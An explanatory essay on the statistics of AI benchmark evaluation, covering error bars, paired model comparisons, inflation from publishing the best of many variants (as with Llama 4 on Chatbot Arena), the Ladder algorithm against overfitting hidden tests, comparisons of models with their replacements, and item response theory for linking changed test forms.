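Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public but, with 66 tasks, about as small as many hidden tests. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 66), or 5.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 56% to 78%. A three-point lead on this test amounts to two tasks, and a different choice of tasks could easily reverse it.

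The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach because evaluators usually want to measure the underlying skill. A client who wants to know how well a model handles command-line work has to account for the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled, though someone who cares only about those 66 tasks can ignore it.

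The questions in real tests are rarely a random sample, though. Artificial Analysis made the hard subset of CritPt by removing the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. The standard error doesn't account for this kind of selection.

### What repeated runs can reduce

A model may also get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller separates this chance in the answers from chance in the choice of questions. If the model answers each question *K* times, then:

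*Variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance of answers ÷ K) ÷ n*

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Repeated runs reduce only the second term, so how much they help depends on how erratic the model is. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. On a hundred questions, that gives these standard errors:

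| Runs per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 |

Two hundred questions answered once would also have a standard error of 3.5 points. In this example, four runs per question therefore reduce the standard error as much as doubling the number of questions, but they require only more computation and expose no new questions. If the model almost always passes or almost always fails each question, repeats are close to useless. Three runs of the whole test are usually enough to show whether the model is this consistent.

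Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times, so the standard error of Kimi's score is at most 5.8 points. It is 5.8 points if the model always passes or always fails each task, and 3.3 points if every task has the same 67% chance of success. Treating three runs of 66 tasks as 198 separate questions gives 3.3 points in either case, which is usually too low.

Published standard errors often seem to be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% below their true size, which would make the true standard error 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one.

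Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove chance from the answers, even though it takes fewer runs than repeating the test. In his example, every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail, so the standard error on a hundred questions stays at 5 points however often the evaluator repeats the test. Repeats at the normal temperature could bring it down towards 2.9. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of his examples.

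### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that success on one question has no bearing on success on the next. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four scenarios, and tasks in the same scenario share files and background. A model that struggles with one scenario's files may do badly on many of its tasks. With an average of *m* questions per group and a correlation *r* between results in the same group, the usual approximation is:

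*Effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four scenarios, or about 23 per scenario. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results on tasks in the same scenario would make the 91 tasks equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and a perfect correlation would make them equivalent to four. Nobody has published the actual correlation, and four scenarios are too few to estimate it well.

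Miller measured the effect on public tests, using Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, 1.9 times on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in different languages, and 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator who can run 90 tasks will therefore learn more from 30 scenarios with three tasks each than from four long scenarios, though 30 scenarios take more work to set up.

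### Two models on the same questions

Suppose an old model and its replacement take the same 100-question test. Both solve 55 of the questions, and neither solves 28. Only the new model solves 12, and only the old model solves 5. The new model scores 67% and the old one 60%.

If the evaluator treats these as unrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points. But the models took the same test, so an unusually hard set of questions would have lowered both scores. Only the 17 questions on which they differ help to rank them. If *b* is the number that only the new model solves and *c* the number that only the old one solves, then:

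*Difference = (b − c) ÷ n*

*Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

The difference is 7 points, with a standard error of √(17 − 0.49) ÷ 100, or about 4.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −1 to +15, so the new model is probably better, but the result isn't conclusive. A simpler check gives a similar answer. If the models were equally good, each of the 17 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would happen about 14% of the time.

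Comparing the models question by question cut the standard error from 6.8 points to 4.1. Without matching scores by question, the evaluator would need 2.8 times as many questions to get the same improvement. Outsiders can't calculate the smaller standard error from the models' two overall percentages, and they can't rerun the models on a hidden test. Miller therefore recommends publishing the score difference for each pair of models, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' scores.

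### How many questions would settle it

To plan a test, the evaluator chooses the smallest true difference that it wants to detect and how often it is willing to miss it. With a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, Miller's formula becomes:

*n = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one question ÷ (true difference)²*

The table assumes that the two models continue to differ on 17% of the questions.

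| True difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 125 |
| 7 points | About 265 |
| 5 points | About 525 |
| 3 points | About 1,475 |

If the new model really is 7 points better, the evaluator needs about 165 more questions. With 130 questions in total, a measured gap of 7 points would just reach significance, but a model with a true lead of 7 points would fall short of that about half the time. The evaluator should choose the final number of questions before looking at more results, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces false alarms more than 5% of the time.

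Some of the 17 disagreements may come from random variation in the answers, which repeated runs would reduce without using up more questions. Miller works through a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. With one run per question, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten runs per question reduce it to 7.5. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 6.6, so an evaluator who wants to detect three-point differences has to write more questions.

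Very large tests can also fail to separate models with similar scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks contain 28,659 questions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

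When a leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, the smallest ones can contribute most of the error. In a two-benchmark average that Yang and Chen analysed, GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but caused about 91% of the variance. In the Artificial Analysis index, at a score of 50% and with one run per question, the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science would add an error of about 0.9 points, while the accuracy score from AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions would add about 0.09. Adding questions therefore reduces the error most in the smallest tests.

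### The best of many variants

These calculations also assume that the developer submitted one model and accepted its score. A developer may instead submit several variants and publish only the best result. Luck then inflates the winner's score, as it does for the best of several prompts. For equally good variants with independent errors, the average overstatement is:

| Variants tested | Overstatement (standard errors) | On a hundred questions, at a score near 50% |
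|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 points |

In practice, the variants share part of their error. If their scores have a correlation *r*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Yang and Chen measured this correlation in a family of small Qwen models. It was 0.46 when they treated single questions as randomly drawn, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects within one benchmark as randomly drawn. The best of 27 variants would overstate a score by about 7 points at the lower correlation and about 3 at the higher one. The evaluator therefore can't correct for selection without knowing a good deal about the variants.

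People outside the company usually don't know how many variants there were, either. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many there could have been with a published lead still being significant. The third-ranked model on one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a significant lead, but the lead would no longer be significant if the developer had picked that model from three or more variants. On another version, a lead of 3.0 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment they showed.

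### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The site converts visitors' votes into ratings similar to Elo, and developers could see the private ratings without having to publish them. Singh, Nan and colleagues found Meta's variants, along with ten from Google, in records of the site's contests from January to March 2025 (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

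To measure how much this raises a rating, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the practice, but their paper gives inconsistent results, a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants and about 100 points from ten.

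LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. They estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. They also said that any developer may test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is part of the purpose.

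LMArena is right about the identical copies. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points each, so a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. But picking the highest score favors lucky copies. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. The two sides' figures are therefore compatible, and the size of the advantage depends mostly on how many votes the developer waits for. Even an 11-point advantage can change a model's rank when four models are within 17 points of each other.

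New votes correct the rating, but if the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves the overstatement. Under its September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena marks the rating of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after release. The site, now called Arena, kept that rule in its April 2026 policy. The 2025 policy still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of three variants at a time and the publication of every score.

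A fixed hidden test gets no new votes. Rerunning the winning variant on the same questions removes the luck in how it happened to answer, but not the luck in which questions the test happened to include, so only fresh questions can fully correct the score.

A second problem with Llama 4 was that Meta advertised the rating of a different version from the one it released. Its launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the version Meta released ranked 32nd. The gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of picking the luckiest of 27 variants,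 because they are different models. For a buyer, this mismatch was the more serious problem, since more votes would have made the 1417 more precise without making it apply to the model on offer. Arena now removes a launched model from the leaderboard if its API doesn't stay available for at least 30 days.

### Overfitting to a test nobody has seen

A developer who sees each score before preparing the next variant can go beyond picking the luckiest variant and gradually fit the model to questions the developer has never read, by keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the rest. An evaluator who adjusts a harness after each hidden score fits the harness to the questions in the same way.

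*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version of this from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions where contestants submit answers to a test and see only their score. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a contestant submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The sheets kept are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a hundred questions, a hundred random sheets would be enough to score about 70% with no knowledge of the subject. For *k* submissions and *n* questions, the false gain is proportional to √(*k* ÷ *n*).

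Developers of foundation models can't usually submit random answers, because the evaluator runs the model. Fitting a model through its scores is therefore slower, but rounding the scores doesn't prevent it unless the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder algorithm, is to announce a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the previous best. With a margin of four points, a series of variants might go like this:

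| Variant | Actual score | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 63% | 60% |
| Third | 67% | 67% |
| Fourth | 65% | 67% |
| Fifth | 69% | 67% |

The developer can't tell that the second variant was slightly better than the first, or that the fourth was worse than the third, so it can't accumulate small gains that come from luck.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the announced best score is very likely to stay below a constant multiple of:

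*∛(log(k × n) ÷ n)*

This bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. On a hundred questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises the bound by about 19%, while the false gain from the random-answer attack could grow tenfold. But the bound is far too loose to use as an error bar on a small test. With ten submissions on a hundred questions, the full formula gives 95% confidence only that the error is below about 65 points.

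The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin: a new submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. Under the random-answer attack on 4,000 questions, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the ranking hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay only shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition.

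The protection weakens if one developer can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore count a company, its subsidiaries and its contractors as one participant.

For a hidden test of about a hundred questions, three scored variants per developer is a reasonable limit until the evaluator replaces the questions. If the three are equally good, the highest score overstates their true performance by less than one standard error on average. The evaluator can apply the Ladder's rule to all three, with a margin of one standard error of the difference, and publish how many variants the developer tried. Developers can test more variants on the development set.

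If a claim depends on the winning variant's exact score, the evaluator should retest that variant on reserve questions that weren't used to select it. Kaggle similarly shows contestants their scores on one part of the test and bases the final ranking on the rest. A score near 50% on 50 reserve questions has a standard error of about seven points, but selection hasn't inflated it.

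## Comparing a model with its replacement

With enough questions, an evaluator can show that a new model scored higher than the old one, but not that the new model caused the rise. By the time a replacement comes out, the evaluator has often improved the harness, raised a limit, corrected some questions or changed the grader, and these changes also affect the new score. The date is different too, and the provider's servers may be in a different state.

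Epoch AI noticed in November 2025 that models were increasingly running out of tokens on FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. It raised the token limit tenfold and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Any model outside that selection still has a score from the lower limit. Comparing that score with a newer model's would count some of the effect of the higher limit as progress, depending on how often the older model had run out of tokens.

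Developers have the same problem when they compare their own models. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test, and the older o3 scored 69.1%. OpenAI had given GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that the same prompt did not benefit o3. Without that sentence, nobody outside the company could have known whether the 5.8-point difference came from the model or the prompt.

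### Testing both models in both harnesses

OpenAI's check is part of a two-by-two design, in which the evaluator runs each model in each harness. These scores are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 46% | 63% | 17 points |
| **Gain from the model** | 6 points | 11 points | |

An evaluator who tested the old model last month and the new one today has only the scores of 40 and 63, and would report a gain of 23 points. The full table shows that the harness accounts for more than half of that gain, whichever change is made first. Changing the model first adds 6 points, and then changing the harness adds 17. In the reverse order, the harness adds 12 points and the model adds 11.

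Switching to the new model adds 6 points in the old harness and 11 in the new one, because the new harness helps the new model more. Each figure is correct for a client using that harness, but their average, 8.5 points, applies to neither harness. To compare baseline capability, the evaluator takes each model's best score, here 63% for the new model and 52% for the old.

With a hundred questions, the five-point difference between the two gains may be due to chance. If each gain has a standard error of four points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of nearly six. The evaluator could then report both gains, but could not claim that the new harness favours the new model.

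Two versions each of the model, harness, effort setting, question set and grader make 32 combinations, which is far too many to run. The evaluator can avoid most of them by keeping the questions and effort setting fixed and running both graders on the same saved answers. The harness still needs new runs because it affects how the model produces its answers.

### When the old model is no longer available

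The evaluator may not have long to run the old model in the new harness. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default in ChatGPT for signed-in users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Anyone comparing ChatGPT's default service before and after the change needed results collected before it.

Suppose the developer in the invented example withdrew the old model before the evaluator had tried it in the new harness, so the 52 is missing. The evaluator still knows that the new model is 6 points better in the old harness, and that the new harness adds 17 points to the new model's score. But it can't tell how much better the new model is in the new harness, which is what most clients will want to know. If *x* is the missing score, that gain is 63 − *x*, and its possible range depends on what the evaluator is willing to assume:

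| Assumption | Missing score | Model's gain in the new harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −37 to 63 points |
| The new harness doesn't hurt the old model | 40% to 100% | −37 to 23 points |
| It also helps the old model no more than the new one | 40% to 57% | 6 to 23 points |

The last assumption is reasonable if engineers built the harness around the new model. But Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness mattered most for weaker models. If the new harness had added 20 points to the old model's score instead of 12, the missing score would be 60% and the new model's gain would be only 3 points, which is below the supposed minimum.

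Other models of similar strength can give a better estimate. Suppose the evaluator has three open models that score about 40% in the old harness, and the new harness raises their scores by 9, 13 and 16 points. If the old model would have gained a similar amount, its score in the new harness would be between 49% and 56%, and the new model's gain over it would be between 7 and 14 points. The harness might have affected the old model differently from all three, but this range is at least based on measurements of the harness's effect.

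An evaluator who never ran the new model in the old harness knows even less. They have only the scores of 40 and 63, and the harness could account for the whole difference. The new model is still available, so they can easily fill this gap with one more run in last month's harness, if they kept a working copy. That run reveals no new questions to the provider.

Saved answers can also replace some missing runs. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest FrontierMath problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the models' earlier solutions. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10%. If a developer had already withdrawn one of those models, Epoch could have corrected its mark for the first problem but not the second.

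### GPT-4's apparent decline

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The paper compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks, including saying whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

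All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can tell the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original study offered no evidence of lost capability.

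Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March model to 51.1% for its replacement. A change of guess can't explain the fall, because always guessing "prime" and always guessing "composite" both score 50% on a balanced test. If the models did as well on the primes as before, the March model must also have been right on about 70% of the composites, so it could tell primes from composites to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may be why the March model did so badly on their numbers.

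Another change in behaviour could account for the fall. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In the first test, the March model's answers averaged 821 characters, while the June model's averaged fewer than four because it answered only yes or no. A model that has stopped working through problems will do worse even if it can still reason through them. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the March model had been working through the problems, since it often listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them. The scores can't show whether the June model had lost the ability. Finding out would have required testing it with prompts that got it to reason again.

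In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but this had a simpler explanation. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the checking program couldn't run the code with those marks. The code itself may have been just as good. A customer whose software ran the answers directly would still have had a problem, so the result could show a fall in as-served performance with no change in baseline capability.

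Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied this problem from the customer's side in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, a case study on detecting toxic comments. They found that model updates could make an existing prompt less accurate and change which prompt worked best. An evaluator who reuses last year's best prompt to keep a comparison fair may therefore underestimate the replacement.

Current models can produce misleading declines in the same ways. Before reporting a drop, the evaluator should compare how often each model refused, how often it gave each possible answer, how many tokens it used and how many answers the grader couldn't read. If the replacement gives much shorter answers or uses a different format, trying a few other prompts on the development questions may recover the loss. On a yes-or-no test, half of the correct answers should be "yes", so that a model can't gain or lose by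 guessing "yes" more often.

Narayanan and Kapoor could check the claim because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. At the time, OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months. Once the March model was gone, they could still have reread its published answers on primes, but they could not have tested it on composites.

### o3 before and after release

A model can also change between the developer's announcement and its release. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize tested both versions on the same semi-private set of a hundred puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, its first benchmark. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and a later comparison by ARC Prize:

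| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released | High effort | 60.8% |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released | Low effort | 41% |

The lower preview score is still about 15 points above the best score for the released model, and several differences could have contributed to this gap. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't get as much computation as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize never reported a score for a preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap the training explains.

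The preview used so much more computation than the released model that this alone made it a poor guide for buyers. ARC Prize lists the preview at $200 per puzzle even in its cheaper configuration, compared with $0.50 for the released model at high effort.

Failed requests made the early results for the released model hard to interpret. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles in April, and 82% of those were correct. ARC Prize kept this run off the leaderboard because too many answers were missing. It also warned that the 82% was probably too high, since the missing puzzles tended to be harder. The score would be about 30% if all the missing answers were wrong and about 93% if they were all right. The later score of 60.8% falls near the middle of that range. At medium effort, seven answers were missing and counted as wrong, so the true score could be from 53% to 60%.

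On FrontierMath, the testers also changed. In OpenAI's December demonstration, o3 scored "a shade over 25%" (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April. Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggests that the results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

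In August 2025, OpenAI published its own score for the released o3, 15.8% at high effort with a Python tool. This is about nine points below its December result and about six above Epoch's. OpenAI didn't say whether its August test used the same harness, computation and problems as its December one, so we can't confidently attribute the nine points to the new model and the six to the change of tester.

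Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, suggest that the testing conditions could even explain the whole gap. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses scores for o3-mini at high effort of 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch. That is a 21-point gap under one model name, compared with about 15 points for o3. To find out how much the release version of o3 had really lost, someone with access to both versions would have had to run them in the same harness on the same problems.

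The FrontierMath results are also hard to compare with newer ones. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12 in June 2026, so scores from before and after that revision need linking before they can be compared. A preview score should keep its own label and date, and a buyer should wait for a score from the released version.

### Gains and losses on individual questions

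Even when the conditions match, a small rise in the average can hide much larger changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured this in two pairs of small open models: Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off. Cacioli, an independent researcher, registered the plan before collecting the data.

Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test, with 500 questions each on physics, law, psychology and economics. It answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers across all the models. Llama's average score rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen's from 44.9% to 47.7%.

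To classify the questions, Cacioli borrowed a method from clinical psychology that tests whether an individual patient has improved by more than measurement error. For each question:

*Reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) ÷ standard error of the difference*

A result above 1.96 counts as an improvement, and one below −1.96 as a decline. With ten answers per question, either one requires the number of correct answers to change by at least two.

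Between the two versions of Qwen, performance improved on 306 questions, declined on 254 and showed no reliable change on 1,440. The net gain of 52 questions is 2.6% of the test, close to the 2.8-point rise in the average score. At the same rates, a hidden test of 100 questions would have about 15 improvements and 13 declines, while the score would rise by less than three points.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Cacioli used one standard error for every question in a pair, although answers vary much more on some questions than on others. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results over ten runs would differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. This is a serious problem for the Llama results, where the changes were smaller. The paper also gives conflicting totals for Llama, with 426 changed questions in some places and 591 in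 others. Qwen's results are more convincing because the median change among its 560 changed questions was nine answers out of ten, which chance can hardly explain.

The declines were uneven across subjects. Qwen3 improved overall but got worse at law, and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics. A law firm that chose Qwen3 for its higher average would have got a worse model for its purpose. An evaluator can publish the number of gains and losses in each subject without revealing any of the questions.

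For the Llama pair, Cacioli also checked how well a single run of each model at temperature zero detected the changes:

| | Reliable change over ten runs | No reliable change over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs showed a change | 246 | 83 |
| Single runs showed no change | 179 | 1,489 |

The single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable. These false alarms made up about 5% of the unchanged questions, not the 25% stated in the abstract. Some of the mismatches may come from the difference in temperature, and the ten-run classification is not a perfect standard.

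These were small, compressed models on a public test, and on more than half of the questions, both versions in a pair were always right or always wrong. The leading models may change more or less from one version to the next. To tell a client which tasks the replacement does worse, an evaluator should repeat the questions that appear to have changed, along with a random sample of the others to detect changes the first comparison missed.

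### Running the comparison before retirement

The best time to compare two models is while the provider offers both. The evaluator should run them on the same days and alternate their requests, so that a fault on the provider's side is more likely to affect both. Fingerprints of each endpoint can show whether either model changed during the test.

If the old model will soon be retired, it should be tested first. It should be run in the new harness, and again in the old harness if the saved run is out of date or incomplete. The new model can be run in both harnesses later. With a hundred questions and three runs of each combination of model and harness, the full two-by-two design requires 1,200 answers. If the developer no longer offers the old model, another host may still have it, but may run it differently.

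The evaluator should keep the full transcripts, the grader's decisions, and any files an agent produced. A later evaluator can then see whether the old model failed at the task or only at the answer format. A frozen copy of the harness, including exact software versions, lets evaluators test the next model under the same conditions as the old one.

The evaluator should also keep an open model on its own machines and run it in every comparison. Its weights never change, so any change in its score must come from the harness, the settings, the questions, the grader or chance. Suppose this control scores 45% in March and 54% in June on the same questions, and the evaluator has changed only the harness. The harness may then also account for about nine points of the gains that models of similar strength made over those months. The control is weak evidence of how the harness affects a much stronger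 model, so the evaluator should add a newer open model from time to time and run it alongside the old one before relying on the new one.

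## Putting scores from changed tests on one scale

The comparisons above work because both models answer the same questions. Rotating the test protects against leaks, but models tested in different rounds then answer different questions. The new questions will rarely be exactly as hard as the old ones, so a model that scores 60% on this quarter's set may be better or worse than one that scored 60% on last quarter's.

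Two public benchmarks from 2024 made rotation popular. LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest sites and records each one's release date, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveBench covers more subjects and regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as maths competitions and news articles.

Rotation stops models from repeating memorised answers, but models can still become too good for the test. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and no longer reports it. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article, describes the revision as a shift from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 inputs to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and neither LiveCodeBench nor LiveBench is among them.

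Raw scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index aren't directly comparable. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with a score of 63. In October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. Because the test changed, we can't tell from these scores whether Anthropic's best model got better or worse.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Exam boards had this problem long before AI evaluators did, because students who sit an exam in different months get different questions. One of their main tools is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

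*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))*

Ability (θ) belongs to the model. Difficulty (*b*) belongs to the question, and is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination (*a*) is how sharply the chance rises as ability passes that point. These are the chances for two questions with the same difficulty, zero:

| Model's ability | Low discrimination (0.5) | High discrimination (2) |
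|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% |

The second question separates models of about average ability very well, but hardly distinguishes a model with an ability of 2 from anything better.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted this formula and two variants of it. The one-parameter version gives all questions the same discrimination, and the three-parameter version adds the chance that a very weak model guesses correctly, which is about 25% on a question with four options. The researchers tested about a hundred language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others, but discrimination was much less consistent. On the maths benchmark, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination,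 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator with few models to test should therefore be wary of small differences in discrimination.

Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a plain average treats all questions as interchangeable. Item response theory accounts for differences between questions, and it can also identify those that more able models are more likely to get wrong. On a hidden test, the answer key for such a question is quite possibly wrong. But the theory needs results from a good number of models, because one model's wrong answers could mean either that the questions are hard or that the model is weak.

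### Linking by common questions and common models

Linking two forms of a test requires something that stays the same, such as a set of questions that appears in both. Suppose forms A and B share 25 questions, and the old model took A while the new model took B. Their results on the shared questions show the difference in ability, and the new model's results on the rest of B show how hard the fresh questions are. This works even if the developer has withdrawn the old model, as long as the evaluator kept its answers. But the shared questions stay in use longer, so they are the most likely to leak.

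The other option is to replace every question and run one or more models on both the old and new versions of the test. Those models must still be available and unchanged the next time the questions change, which favours open models that the evaluator runs on its own machines.

Suppose one such anchor model scores 50% on form A and 40% on form B, and a new model scores 60% on B. To estimate the new model's score on A, the evaluator converts the percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong:

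| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 50% (log-odds 0) | 40% (log-odds −0.41) |
| New model | Unknown | 60% (log-odds 0.41) |

Form B lowered the anchor's log-odds by 0.41. If all questions discriminate equally well, a harder form should lower every model's log-odds by roughly the same amount. The new model's log-odds of 0.41 on form B would therefore rise to about 0.81 on form A, a score of 69%.

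Adding the anchor's ten-point difference to 60% would have given 70%, almost the same result. The two methods differ more near the ends of the scale. A model that scored 95% on B would get an impossible 105% on A by addition and about 97% by log-odds.

The estimate of 69% is very uncertain. The standard error of a log-odds value is:

*Standard error = 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))*

With a hundred questions per form, each of the three known scores has a standard error of about 0.20. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.35, and the 95% interval for the new model runs from 0.12 to 1.50 in log-odds, or about 53% to 82%. With an interval that wide, an evaluator could miss almost any difference between a model and its replacement.

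More anchor models would narrow it. If they have similar scores and independent errors, the interval changes like this:

| Anchor models | 95% interval for the new model on form A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% to 82% |
| 4 | 58% to 79% |
| Very many | 60% to 77% |

The last row is still wide because the new model itself answered only a hundred questions.

With a single anchor, the evaluator also can't tell whether the forms differ in discrimination. Suppose a second, stronger anchor scores 70% on both forms. Form B is then harder than A only for the weaker anchor. A straight line through the two anchors' log-odds gives the new model about 63% on A instead of 69%. The evaluator therefore needs anchors of different strengths, ideally some weaker and some stronger than the models that clients care about.

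### Epoch AI's method for whole benchmarks

An evaluator can fit the formula to its own question-by-question results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this with several maths tests to produce a single index. But most published results are percentages for whole benchmarks, so Epoch also has a method that works with those.

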